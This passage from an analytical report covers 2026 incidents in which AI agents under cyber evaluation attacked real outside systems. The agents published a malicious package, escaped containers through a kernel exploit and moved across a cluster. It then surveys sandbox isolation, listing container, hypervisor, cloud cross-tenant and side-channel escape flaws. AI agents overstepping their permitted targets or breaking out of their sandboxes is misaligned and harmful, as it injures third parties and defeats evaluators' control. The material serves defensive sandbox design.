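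The run behind the incident that Anthropic found in August was not among the 141,006, so the incident can't be added to the count to give a rate of 7 in 141,006. Irregular reports a rate of fewer than 1 in 10,000 "advanced simulations", but doesn't say how many simulations there were or which customers' models it counted. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular reports how often an agent attacks outsiders when its connection is open and its intended target is out of reach, which would be the useful number for an evaluator deciding how to build a sandbox.

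AISI's figures are better for comparing models because they come from the same two ranges over the same few days. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included unsanctioned actions, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs (3%). The other five models had none in 44 runs. AISI's summary doesn't show how each model's runs were divided between the two ranges, so differences between the tasks may explain some of the gap, though it seems too large for them to explain all of it.

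### Bad setup or bad behaviour?

Irregular argues that the attacks on the shared domain reveal nothing notable about any model, because most leading models could exploit such a poorly protected site. That is a fair point about ability, but it doesn't explain why an agent would choose to attack a site outside the addresses it had been given. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also emphasizes the setup. It describes a single problem in the evaluation supply chain, where several developers depend on the same contractor, rather than four separate model failures.

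Anthropic at first held a similar view. On 30 July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment is the match between a model's behaviour and what its developers want. The prompts had said there was no internet, and the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. By 31 August, Anthropic was describing both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. The models had reasoned toward convenient conclusions, and they had been reckless. In September it withdrew its earlier claim about what the models had believed, saying it had relied too heavily on their written reasoning.

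The change is based mainly on experiments with the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic showed each tool result from the transcript, on its own, to a fresh copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged a sign that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed the run from the moment before the model committed to publishing the package, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of cases. Telling it plainly that the site was live on the public internet did stop it from publishing there, although in 22% of replays it then searched for a simulated alternative. The false statement in the prompt therefore doesn't fully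 explain the model's behaviour, because Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence and still often went ahead.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for it to take part. In replays, proof that the company was a genuine business made almost no difference, and the model still accessed the site in about two-thirds of cases. A notice on the site forbidding access cut this to 23%, and most of the remaining access was reading. A direct instruction from the operator reduced access to zero. This incident fits the operational explanation much better, since one clear sentence about permission might have prevented it.

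Anthropic's best news in July was that the research model had stopped on its own after recognising a real company. That looks like luck, because in replays from the same point the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases.

AISI's incident is harder to explain as a setup failure. Nobody had told the agents they were offline, and the internet connection worked as intended. The faulty prompts probably made matters worse, but AISI found the same behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI is still unsure how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic later judged Mythos 5's behaviour in this test to be severe.

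Training may explain part of the difference between models. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that it can't finish a task. Staff found the version without these exercises more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company is now "reasonably confident" that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. In simulated exercises modelled on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with about a third for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The simulations are a flawed test because the models did harm only when they had concluded that some part of the situation was fake, which is true in a simulation.

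The network setup and the models' behaviour both contributed, but they are not equally easy to fix. If Irregular's network had been closed as planned, its six incidents would almost certainly not have happened, whichever model was running. Better behaviour lowers the risk without removing it, and instructions can lose their effect during a run. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted targets immediately before a harmful step, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays, compared with 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. These runs lasted well over a thousand actions, so a sentence at the top of the prompt gives third parties little protection.

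How much outsiders can verify varies from case to case. Some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, but there is independent evidence against that. GitHub confirmed that the agents in AISI's test had broken its terms of service. Hakan (2026) reports in *Edition 14* that hobbyists who hunt for traces of AI agents online identified the PyPI package before Anthropic released the transcript's details in September, and confirms the match.

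Irregular's account is the hardest to check because it names no customers or models and includes no transcripts. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement giving METR access to its other transcripts and its staff. Irregular says every disclosure by its customers stems from a single evaluation scenario, while Anthropic says each of its first three incidents had a different one. Irregular may mean only the attacks on the shared domain, but the malicious package and the two lost targets don't fit that description.

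## How well does a container or virtual machine hold an agent?

In the 2026 incidents, only OpenAI's agents are known to have broken out of containers, twice on 9 July and again on 19 July. A container is the weakest boundary in common use for untrusted code. Virtual machines are much stronger, but researchers found several ways to escape them in 2026.

### What separates a container from its host

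A program in a container is an ordinary process on the host, and the host's kernel restricts it in three ways. Namespaces limit what the process can see by giving it its own file tree, process list and network interfaces. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time it can use. System-call filters reject kinds of system calls that the program shouldn't need, where a system call is a request to the kernel, for example to open a file or send data.

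The kernel enforces all three restrictions and also handles the container's requests. If it mishandles a request that the filter permits, an agent may be able to run its own code inside the kernel, where none of the restrictions apply and every container on the machine is exposed. A stricter filter reduces this risk but can't eliminate it, because it must still permit the requests the software needs. The flaw that OpenAI's agents used on 19 July was in code for sending a common type of network packet, according to the security company Corgea (2026).

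Many containers are also badly configured, and *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026) found that leading models reliably escaped from containers with common configuration mistakes.

### Putting more between the agent and the kernel

gVisor is a program that imitates a kernel. It is called a user-space kernel because it runs without a real kernel's privileges. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) describes its two parts: the Sentry, which answers most of a container's system calls itself, and the Gofer, which passes requests for files to the host. An agent would normally have to find a flaw in the Sentry and then another in the host's kernel, using the smaller set of calls that gVisor makes. The paper rates this isolation below that of a virtual machine because the host still handles some of the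 calls.

A microVM has its own real kernel. AWS's Firecracker is a virtual machine monitor, the program that starts a virtual machine and imitates its devices. It relies on KVM, the hypervisor built into the Linux kernel. To escape, an agent that takes over the kernel inside a microVM still has to find a flaw in KVM, in Firecracker or in the host code that handles the microVM's traffic. Firecracker imitates only a few devices, which leaves little code to attack. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a companion program, the jailer, that confines Firecracker in case an agent breaks into it.

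Kata Containers offers similar protection to operators who already work with containers. It runs each container, or small group of containers, in a lightweight virtual machine (*Containing the Autonomous Operator*, 2026). Commercial sandboxes for AI agents often use Firecracker directly, and *SideKernel* (2026) names E2B and Vercel as examples. Vercel (2026) puts a container inside each microVM, but says that "the microVM, not the container, is the security boundary".

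A full virtual machine works like a microVM but usually imitates many more devices, such as displays and USB ports. It can run Windows or a complete desktop, which some tests need, but each extra device adds code that an agent could attack. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) concludes from tests with agents that traditional virtual machines are inadequate for confining them and that Firecracker provided some containment.

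Renting a dedicated physical host keeps other customers' machines off the hardware the agent runs on. The container or virtual machine is no harder to escape, but a broken hypervisor exposes only the evaluator, and hardware leaks between customers are no longer a concern. To reach other customers, the agent would have to get through the provider's network or the equipment that manages the server.

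### Disclosed escapes

The table lists escape vulnerabilities by the layer that failed. Severity is on the industry's CVSS scale, which goes up to 10. Several entries mention nested virtualisation, which lets a virtual machine run other virtual machines inside it.

| Layer | Flaw | Severity | Affected | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container runtime | CVE-2024-21626 (January 2024) | 8.6 | runc 1.0.0-rc93 to 1.1.11 | runc 1.1.12 |
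| Container runtime | CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881 (November 2025) | 7.3 for the first two | Two affect all earlier runc versions; CVE-2025-52565 starts at 1.0.0-rc3 | runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 |
| GPU support software | CVE-2025-23266 (July 2025) | 9.0 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit up to 1.17.7 | Version 1.17.8 |
| Host kernel, from a container | CVE-2026-53362 (July 2026) | 7.8 | Linux, including Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 | Kernel updates from each vendor |
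| Virtual machine monitor | CVE-2026-5747 (April 2026) | 7.5 | Firecracker 1.13.0 to 1.14.3, and 1.15.0 | Firecracker 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 |
| Hypervisor | Januscape, CVE-2026-53359 (July 2026) | 7.8 or 8.8 | KVM on Intel and AMD since 2010, with nested virtualisation | Seven kernel releases of 4 July, from 5.10.260 to 7.1.3 |
| Hypervisor | Zapscape, CVE-2026-64561 (August 2026) | 7.0 | KVM on Intel and AMD, with nested virtualisation | Updated stable kernels |
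| Host networking code, from a microVM | PwnEscape, CVE-2026-99999 (October 2026) | 9.3 | Linux hosts | A partial fix in the main Linux kernel |
| Hypervisor | CVE-2026-99312 (November 2026) | 8.8 or 5.6 | KVM on AMD, with nested virtualisation | Kernel releases of 17 November |

A container runtime sets up containers using the host's privileges, so a mistake in it can leave an opening even if the kernel has no flaw. Docker and many other systems start their containers with a runtime called runc. A 2024 flaw in runc gave containers a way into the host's file system. Sarai (2025) announced three more flaws on 5 November 2025 in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*. All three bypass runc's protection of sensitive kernel files. Companies on a notification list had received the advisory on 16 October. AWS updated its container services on the day of the public announcement, according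 to BeyondMachines.

CNCF (2025), an industry foundation for cloud software, says an attacker can exploit the three flaws by starting containers with custom mounts, settings that make chosen files available inside the container. An agent in a container that somebody else configured usually can't do that. The risk is higher if the agent is allowed to build or start containers itself, or if the evaluator runs task containers supplied by outsiders. BeyondMachines recommends user namespaces as the most effective protection, because they give the root user inside a container only the rights of an ordinary user on the host.

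The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to a GPU, runs partly with the host's privileges. A 2025 flaw in the toolkit let a malicious container run code on the host. After a hacking contest in 2026, Trend Micro warned that successful attacks on the toolkit could still give access to the host. Most evaluators can probably leave the toolkit out, since the language model runs outside the sandbox and few hacking tasks need a GPU.

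Severity scores are only a rough guide to these risks. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* gives Januscape 7.8, while the public CVE record gives it 8.8. For CVE-2026-99312, the Linux kernel team's score was 8.8 and Red Hat's preliminary score was 5.6. Red Hat expected the flaw only to crash machines, although researchers had already used it to read a host's memory.

### The breakouts at OpenAI

Neither of the agents that gained root on their virtual machines on 9 July is known to have got through the hypervisor. But both had the root access needed to exploit most of the 2026 hypervisor flaws. Januscape had become public on 6 July.

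On 19 July, agents noticed that the host machine's Linux kernel had a recently published flaw, CVE-2026-53362. OpenAI reports that the agents downloaded an exploit for it, adapted it to the machine and used it to escape from the package mirror's container. This gave them root on a worker node, one of the machines in the cluster, and from there they moved through the connected systems. Stronger sandboxes around the agents would not have protected the mirror's container, so an evaluator also has to isolate the services that its agents use.

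The kernel's developers had already fixed the flaw, but the machine didn't have the fix. *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (Alsawaf, 2026) shows how easily an operator could have missed it. Alsawaf, an engineer at the Linux vendor CIQ, had Anthropic's models sort all 481 kernel vulnerabilities published since 1 July, at a cost of about $192. In his report of 23 July, he found no industry-wide emergency but warned that some less common setups were at risk. He set aside CVE-2026-53362, which OpenAI's agents had used four days earlier, and Januscape because both were already fixed. That may be sensible for an ordinary company, but a machine that runs hacking agents needs the fixes installed before the next test.

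The official warning came 39 days after the breakout and one day after OpenAI's technical report. On 27 August, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies three days to respond, according to Smith (2026), in *CVE-2026-53362 Exploited for Linux Container Escape*. CISA listed an Artifactory flaw at the same time, according to Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws*. OpenAI's report describes agents exploiting that flaw too, so its agents may be the reason for both entries. Automated forecasts gave no better warning, as SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-53362* shows a 1% estimated chance of exploitation next to the confirmation that somebody had exploited the flaw.

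On 20 July, OpenAI required every workload in the research environment to run in a microVM sandbox, and at first blocked all outbound network access. Its longer-term plan requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted model code, with separate network controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. Anthropic also moved its high-risk cyber sandboxes to "more robust isolation" in August, and now has unreleased models try to break out of its virtualisation software.

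### A bad year for virtual machines

If the agents had used the 19 July exploit inside their own sandbox, a microVM would probably have contained it, because the exploit would have given them control of only the microVM's kernel. But several flaws in 2026 let code inside a virtual machine reach its host.

The Januscape flaw had been in KVM for about 16 years. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the public demonstration crashes the host and every other virtual machine on it, and that the researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, says he has an unreleased version that runs code on the host as root. Kim had published ITScape, the first public escape from KVM on ARM processors, in June. In August he disclosed Zapscape, which The Hacker News (2026) describes as another route to root on the host. VirtFusion's *Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561)* calls the three "The KVM Escape Trilogy". The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel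 Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access* (2026) covers another KVM flaw on ARM from September.

In November, researchers used a flaw in the KVM hypervisor to read about 127 GB of a host's memory from a virtual machine they had rented from the cloud provider DigitalOcean. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) notes that a host's memory can include that of other customers' virtual machines. The researchers also changed a host's kernel memory, but only on their own server. A 2022 fix for a different security problem had introduced the flaw. Xen, another widely used hypervisor, had two flaws that month that let one virtual machine read and write the memory of others, according to The Hacker News' *Xen Hypervisor Flaws Let One Malicious VM Read and Write Any Other* (2026).

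Many of the KVM flaws work only where the host offers nested virtualisation, which a microVM inside a rented virtual machine normally needs. The attacks start from root in the rented machine, so an agent would first have to escape the microVM. It could then try to attack the provider's hypervisor through nested virtualisation, a feature that failed repeatedly in 2026, and other tenants could be on the same host. Evaluators can avoid nesting by renting whole physical servers and running microVMs directly on them, as Vercel does on servers from AWS.

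Optional features account for a large share of these flaws. The April flaw in Firecracker affects only operators who have switched on a faster way of connecting devices. Alsawaf's list includes an escape through AMD's SEV-SNP, a security feature that encrypts a virtual machine's memory. Switching off features that a test doesn't need therefore removes some risk with little downside.

PwnEscape was a flaw in the host's ordinary networking code, not in an optional feature, so the host was vulnerable even when Firecracker worked as designed. Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found it during a contest in which Vercel paid up to $50,000 per report. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) says that Yibelo read host memory from Vercel's live sandboxes, but took control of a host only in his own laboratory. Vercel says nobody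 in the contest showed that they had read a customer's files or secrets. In November, OpenNET's *Выход из виртуального окружения Firecracker* (2026) reported a demonstration that used the flaw to escape Firecracker and gain root on the host.

Yibelo's main tool was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack. The work shows that a model available in 2026 can do much of the reasoning behind an escape from a hardened microVM. People directed the work and checked the results, so it isn't evidence that an agent could have done this alone.

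Firecracker's own code also had two flaws in 2026, although AWS says neither affected its services. The January flaw, CVE-2026-1386, was in the jailer and could let a user overwrite files on the host. Versions 1.13.2 and 1.14.1 fix it. Anthropic reported the April flaw, CVE-2026-5747. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), an attacker who wants to use it to run code on the host needs root access inside the microVM and further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. A custom kernel is unusual for most customers but less so for an evaluator that tests attacks on particular kernels. Action1's *CVE-2026-5747* found no verified case of the April flaw being exploited.

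An evaluator can update Firecracker but not the provider's hypervisor. Ubuntu notes that the fix for Januscape has to go into the hypervisor's kernel. DigitalOcean updated its machines for the November flaw without any action from customers, but some Linux distributions had no update ready when Januscape became public.

A virtual machine holds an agent much better than a container does. Agents have escaped from containers in real tests, while most publicly known escapes from virtual machines were achieved by specialists in contests and laboratories. Google offers up to $250,000 for a full escape from KVM, which suggests how hard such escapes are to find. But flaws that allow them now turn up every month or two, so evaluators should expect their virtual machines to be vulnerable at times during a long series of tests.

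### Costs in speed, GPU access and compatibility

Startup time matters little when testing agents. A Firecracker microVM boots in the low hundreds of milliseconds, according to *Tracekit Box* (2026), while an ExploitGym task can take more than an hour. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and microVMs are too cumbersome for a different kind of work, a piece of Python code that runs for 50 milliseconds. Operators who need many short sessions can keep a pool of sandboxes running.

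gVisor slows some operations and barely affects others. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare agents, reports an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds per network connection and sequential file reads that take roughly 20 to 40% longer. Those agents waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each answer from the model, so the delay hardly showed. A hacking agent that compiles large programs or runs one thousands of times to find a crash would probably notice it more.

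Memory is the larger expense for microVMs. At the limits DeepSeek reports for its platform, a test needs four times as many machines with microVMs as with containers. That is a significant cost for a developer running hundreds of thousands of sandboxes, but an evaluator with a few hundred cyber tasks can usually afford it.

GPUs are harder to combine with strong isolation. Containers can share the host's GPU driver, which is convenient but gives the agent more host code to attack. A virtual machine usually needs a whole GPU assigned to it, and Firecracker emulates only a few devices, none of them a GPU. Evaluators whose tasks need a GPU will therefore usually choose a more fully featured virtual machine.

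The type of isolation that works depends on the task. *Sandlock* notes that gVisor can cause problems for build tools that rely on fine details of system calls. gVisor also can't replace Linux in a test of attacks on the Linux kernel, because it is a different kernel with different flaws. An ordinary container would be worse, since the agent would be attacking the host's kernel. These tests need a virtual machine, whatever the cost.

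### What a virtual machine can't do about an open network

A virtual machine does not stop an agent that can simply connect to the internet, as AISI's test showed. Anthropic writes that in the incidents at Irregular its models "had no need to 'hack out' of anything". As far as the public record shows, no agent harmed a third party in the 2026 incidents by breaking through a hypervisor. An evaluator with limited time should therefore close the network before replacing containers with microVMs.

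Host isolation matters because an agent with root access to a machine can switch off any firewall running there and take any credentials stored there. Network controls outside the machine can still stop such an agent, as OpenAI's briefly did on 9 July.

A strong virtual machine can also have a weak network filter. In October, the security startup AIR disclosed a flaw in the filter of Vercel Sandbox, the product in which Yibelo had found PwnEscape. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that an agent could have used the flaw to send data outside the approved networks without breaking out of the microVM.

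## Can one cloud customer reach another through the provider?

Security researchers have crossed from one cloud customer's account into others many times, and in a few cases they could have reached every customer of a service. They usually crossed through shared software that the provider runs for all its customers, and seldom needed to break a hypervisor. Nobody has publicly reported a test agent reaching other customers' accounts on the cloud it was running on, although the attack on Hugging Face came close.

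### One program working for everybody

A customer who rents a virtual machine gets a separate kernel, but one who rents a managed service, such as a database that the provider installs and updates, may get little more than an account. The accounts have separate bills and permission rules, but their requests all arrive at one interface, and the same program behind it checks who sent each request and then fetches the data.

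Some programs that a cloud provider runs to serve its customers need access to many customers' data. A customer who can make such a program run foreign code, or mislead it about who is making a request, can use the program's access. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone has tricked into misusing its authority. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Apigee Cross-Tenant Data Exfiltration via Confused Deputy* describes a 2026 example in Apigee, a Google product for managing the interfaces between programs. Apigee's internal analytics system could read files that other customers had stored with Google, and an attacker could direct the system to those files.

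### The main cases since 2021

| Case | Made public | What failed | Who was exposed | Evidence of abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosDB | August 2021 | A feature of Azure Cosmos DB, Microsoft's database service | Thousands of customers | None known |
| Azurescape | September 2021 | The shared clusters behind Azure Container Instances | Customers with containers on the same cluster | None known |
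| CVE-2025-55241 | September 2025 | A check on identity tokens in Microsoft Entra ID | Nearly every organisation using Entra ID | None in Microsoft's records, which had gaps |
| CosmosEscape | July 2026 | The program that runs customers' queries in Azure Cosmos DB | Every database in the service, including Microsoft's own | None in Microsoft's access logs |

Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found the ChaosDB vulnerability. Security Affairs quotes them as writing that they obtained 25 secrets, used six of them, and believed they had nearly taken over the whole service in less than a week. They stopped because they were not comfortable going further. In Azurescape, researchers at Palo Alto Networks escaped from their own container through a runc flaw that had been public since 2019, then took control of a cluster that ran other customers' containers.

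Entra ID handles logins for organisations using Microsoft's cloud. Dirk-jan Mollema found that one of its older interfaces accepted an internal Microsoft token from his own test organisation as proof of identity in another organisation. In *One Token to rule them all*, Mollema (2025) writes that he could have become an administrator of any organisation, except probably those in separate national clouds. No customer setting would have prevented this. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Microsoft fixed it three days after his report and found no sign of abuse in its records. But the service did not log the issuing of these tokens, and the old interface did not log what anyone read through it. An intruder could therefore have read data unnoticed, though changes to an account would usually have left a trace.

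The most serious disclosure of 2026 again concerned Cosmos DB. Wiz's *CosmosEscape* explains that the service turned queries in one of its query languages into program code and ran it under incomplete restrictions. A query against the researchers' own database could therefore run any code on the DB Gateway, a program that served many customers. The gateway could obtain a signing key that unlocked any account in the service. The key also opened a directory of accounts, where the researchers could look up a particular organisation's databases. Because the gateway also enforced network isolation, putting a database on a private network would not have protected an evaluator from this attack.

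Wiz reported the flaw on 20 November 2025, and Microsoft blocked the entry point within 48 hours but did not finish replacing the underlying design until July 2026. Providers of managed services can typically protect all their customers in a day or two without the customers doing anything, but the customers have to wait for the provider to repair the underlying design and may not know that a repair is pending.

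Several smaller cases show that many different features can fail. Tenable's *Microsoft Azure Data Explorer Cross-Tenant Data Leak with Custom Dashboard* describes a way to steal data by sharing a dashboard. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Vertex AI Workbench Cross-Tenant Full Account Takeover* describes a way to steal a user's credentials with very little action from the victim. Both date from 2026. Amiad's *Preemptively Mitigating Cross-Tenant Vulnerabilities* reports that another flaw in Apigee put the logs and analytics data of thousands of organisations at risk. Google fixed it, and nobody detected any abuse.

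Omer Amiad's company, Focal Security, also reported three flaws in Google's Gemini Enterprise, Cloud Run and Vertex AI. Amiad writes that attackers could exploit all three by creating a storage folder under a name that a victim's service would later use. Mythos 5 did much the same on PyPI when it registered the name of a package it expected the simulated company to install. An agent could therefore come up with this kind of attack without special knowledge of clouds.

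### Judging a service with PEACH

After the early cases, Wiz complained that there had been little public discussion of how to prevent them. In 2022 it published *Introducing PEACH, a tenant isolation framework for cloud applications*, which sets out a method for reviewing how well a service separates its customers. According to Wiz's *Modeling Tenant Isolation*, the reviewer first lists the interfaces that customers can use. A complex interface, such as a database client, is more likely to contain a flaw than a simple data entry form. For each interface, the reviewer notes whether customers share it or get their own copy, identifies the boundary behind it and judges how strong that boundary is.

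The five letters stand for privileges, encryption, authentication, connectivity and hygiene, which make a boundary stronger. The table applies them to Cosmos DB as Wiz found it. The interface was complex because customers could send queries in a full query language, and all customers shared the gateway that ran those queries. Only the restrictions on the generated code separated a customer's query from the gateway.

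| Factor | Question | Cosmos DB before the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges | Does the shared part have only the access it needs? | No. It could obtain the key to any account |
| Encryption | Does each customer's data have its own encryption key? | Unknown, but an intruder with the account key could read the data anyway |
| Authentication | Do the service's internal connections use different keys for different customers? | No. One signing key worked for all customers and regions |
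| Connectivity | Does the service block internal connections that it doesn't need? | Not well enough. The gateway could reach private databases |
| Hygiene | Has the provider removed leftover secrets, tools and logs? | Unclear. The credentials on the cluster were in use, not left over |

The broken restrictions let the researchers into one shared program, and the failures in privileges and authentication then gave them access to everything. The same flaw would have been far less serious if the gateway had held a key for only the account it was serving.

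The method suggests three remedies: simplify the interface, strengthen the boundaries between customers, or give each customer their own copy of the interface. Wiz considers well-hardened virtualisation good enough however complex the interface is. That view was easier to accept before the hypervisor flaws of 2026, but well-hardened virtualisation is still a much better boundary than restrictions on generated code.

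An evaluator can't complete this review for a provider's service. From outside, a customer can usually see how complex an interface is and sometimes whether others share it, but has to ask the provider about the rest. Wiz itself learned about the signing key only after it had broken in. PEACH is more useful for shared services that the evaluator runs. OpenAI's package mirror would have failed on authentication, because all the agents used the same credentials, and on connectivity, because it could reach the internet.

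### Leaks through a shared processor

A customer can also get information about others on the same physical server through the processor. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, which it can read faster than main memory. A program can sometimes work out what another customer's program has been doing by timing its own operations. Processors also predict which instructions will come next and start on them early. They discard the results of a wrong prediction, but traces remain in the cache, and a family of attacks that began with Spectre in 2018 reads secrets from those traces.

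*Bit of a Close Talker* (2025) credits Ristenpart and colleagues with the idea of a co-location attack, in which the attacker first gets a virtual machine onto the victim's server. In 2009, they did this on Amazon's cloud by starting many machines, or by starting them at the right time, and then used side channels to gather information about their neighbours. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (2024) later demonstrated a complete attack of this kind on Google's Cloud Run.

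The table gives the main results since then.

| Attack | Conditions | Leak rate | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1TF Reloaded (2025) | Root access in a virtual machine on an older Intel processor, up to the Coffee Lake generation | About 1 byte per second | A Linux patch, and keeping customers' memory out of the hypervisor's reach |
| VMScape (2025) | A virtual machine under KVM and QEMU on AMD Zen 1 to 5 or Intel Coffee Lake | 32 bytes per second | Linux kernel updates |
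| Spectre on Cloudflare Workers (published 2026) | A script in the same process as the victim's | Up to 12 bits per second | Hardware protection for each customer's memory, and better detection |
| Interrupt injection (2026) | A program on the same Linux system, shown on AMD Zen 2 | 5.47 bytes per second | A Linux kernel fix from June 2026 |

L1TF Reloaded is the best evidence that such attacks work on a real commercial cloud. L1TF is a 2018 flaw that lets a virtual machine read whatever is in the fastest cache of its processor core. Providers had dealt with it by clearing that cache at certain moments and keeping different customers off the same core. In *Rain*, Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues made the old flaw work again by using code in the hypervisor to bring other data into the cache.

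On Google's cloud, 25 of 28 attempts recovered the private key of a web server in another virtual machine. A successful attempt took 14.2 hours on average, nearly all of it spent finding the right place in memory. Reading the key took less than half an hour. Heavy activity on the server made little difference. On AWS, the researchers could read some of the host's memory but not other customers' data, because AWS keeps that data out of the hypervisor's own address space. Saidi says in *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded* that customers on AWS's current virtualisation system were not at risk. Google has since added a similar protection on the affected processors. It also paid the researchers more than $150,000, the largest reward its cloud programme had ever given. Neither company's monitoring detected the attacks, which went on for months.

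A test agent could run for fourteen hours, since some of the runs that attacked real systems lasted longer, but a two-hour limit like ExploitGym's would rule out an average attempt. The researchers have published their code, and OpenAI's agents showed on 19 July that they could adapt a published exploit to a specific machine. But an agent in a container would first need root access to the virtual machine. It would then need a vulnerable processor, an unpatched host and another customer on that host whose data was worth reading. Hertogh and colleagues estimated that 4 of AWS's 10 general-purpose machine types with Intel processors, and 4 of Google's 20 Intel types, might still run on affected chips.

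VMScape, a faster attack from ETH Zurich, reads the memory of QEMU, a program on the host that imitates devices for virtual machines. SC Media reports that an attacker could get a disk encryption key in 128 seconds, or just under 13 minutes including preparation, with a success rate of 43%. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) says that existing defences cover the problem once Linux applies them to programs like QEMU.

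Isolation is weaker on Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' short scripts, because tens of thousands of customers can share a single process. In *A revisit of remote Spectre attacks on Cloudflare Workers*, Schwarzl and Pedersen describe how Cloudflare's own team read a secret from another script on the live service with 99% accuracy. The attack read 12 bits per second, 360 times as fast as the previous attack on the service. The team could easily get its script running alongside the victim's. The detection system missed the attack because it acted only after a script had finished, and the team could keep one running for hours. Cloudflare has fixed these weaknesses and found no sign that anyone else had used them in the previous three years.

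The 2026 interrupt attack hasn't been shown to work between virtual machines. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a program without special privileges read the file of password hashes on its own Linux system in five of ten attempts. The attack is a greater concern when agents run in containers, since these share a kernel. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* attributes the problem to Linux's defence against an earlier flaw. Intel plans no further measures.

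Some sharing is easier to avoid, such as a host keeping one cached copy of a file for several containers or virtual machines. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) found timing leaks between containers, and between virtual machines, when the host does this, though it does not demonstrate a complete attack. Two sandboxes that can affect each other's timing can in principle exchange messages, and agents at OpenAI went to some trouble to do that by other means.

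### What a dedicated host removes

No other customer shares a dedicated host, so an agent there can leak only the evaluator's data or the host's. This also rules out Ristenpart's attack, which requires sharing a host with the target.

A dedicated server is not itself any safer than a shared one. Hertogh and colleagues ran their attacks on dedicated hosts to avoid endangering real customers, and both AWS and Google confirmed that these hosts use the same hardware and software as shared ones. Only the rule for placing virtual machines is different. Anything an intruder learns about the provider's hypervisor on a dedicated host is therefore likely to be useful against shared hosts too. Dedicated hosts also don't prevent attacks through managed services. CosmosEscape began with a database query, so the attacker's choice of server made no difference.

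For most tests, a dedicated host is worth paying for mainly because it protects against hypervisor flaws. Slow leaks between random neighbours are a weaker reason, because an agent trying to finish a task gains little from a stranger's memory and can't choose its neighbour unless it can create new virtual machines.

### The container at Modal

In July, OpenAI's agents took over a Modal customer's container from the public internet, through an application the customer had left open to anyone. Modal says the agents' code ran inside that container, within its normal isolation, and that no other customer's work was affected. "Their code had a vulnerability that was exploited," Modal's technology chief said of the customer in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

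Modal made these statements itself and has an obvious interest in them, but they fit what Hugging Face and OpenAI have published. They are only modest evidence that Modal's isolation is strong. The container already gave the agents what they needed, a place to run code with open internet access, so they had little reason to attack the platform underneath. The case is better evidence that a customer can leave its own systems open to everyone, including agents from someone else's test, even when the provider keeps its tenants well separated.

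### What providers let customers test

As of 2025, the three largest providers had published similar rules, which let customers attack what they run themselves but require them to leave other customers alone. Providers revise these rules, so an evaluator should read the current version before each series of tests.

AWS let customers test their own resources on a list of common services, including virtual machines, without asking first. It prohibited flooding attacks and any testing of its infrastructure or of the services themselves. Microsoft also required no notice. It banned scanning other customers' systems and deliberately accessing their data. Customers could try to break out of the container in certain shared services, but had to stop and report it immediately if they succeeded. Google required no notice either, as long as the tests affected only the customer's own projects and followed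 its terms of use.

So an evaluator was allowed to run an ordinary cyber evaluation with both the agent and its target on the evaluator's own machines. But an agent that probed the provider's storage service or control plane for flaws could put the evaluator in breach, regardless of its prompt.

Rules like Microsoft's also depend on the tester knowing when to stop, which human researchers mostly do. Mollema tried his method only on organisations he had permission to use, and the day after he reported it, Microsoft asked him to halt. Hertogh and colleagues told AWS and Google in advance which machines they would attack and when. An agent is much less dependable, as Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 run showed. An evaluator whose test might touch shared services should get the provider's written agreement and a contact who can stop the test.

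### How likely is this way out?

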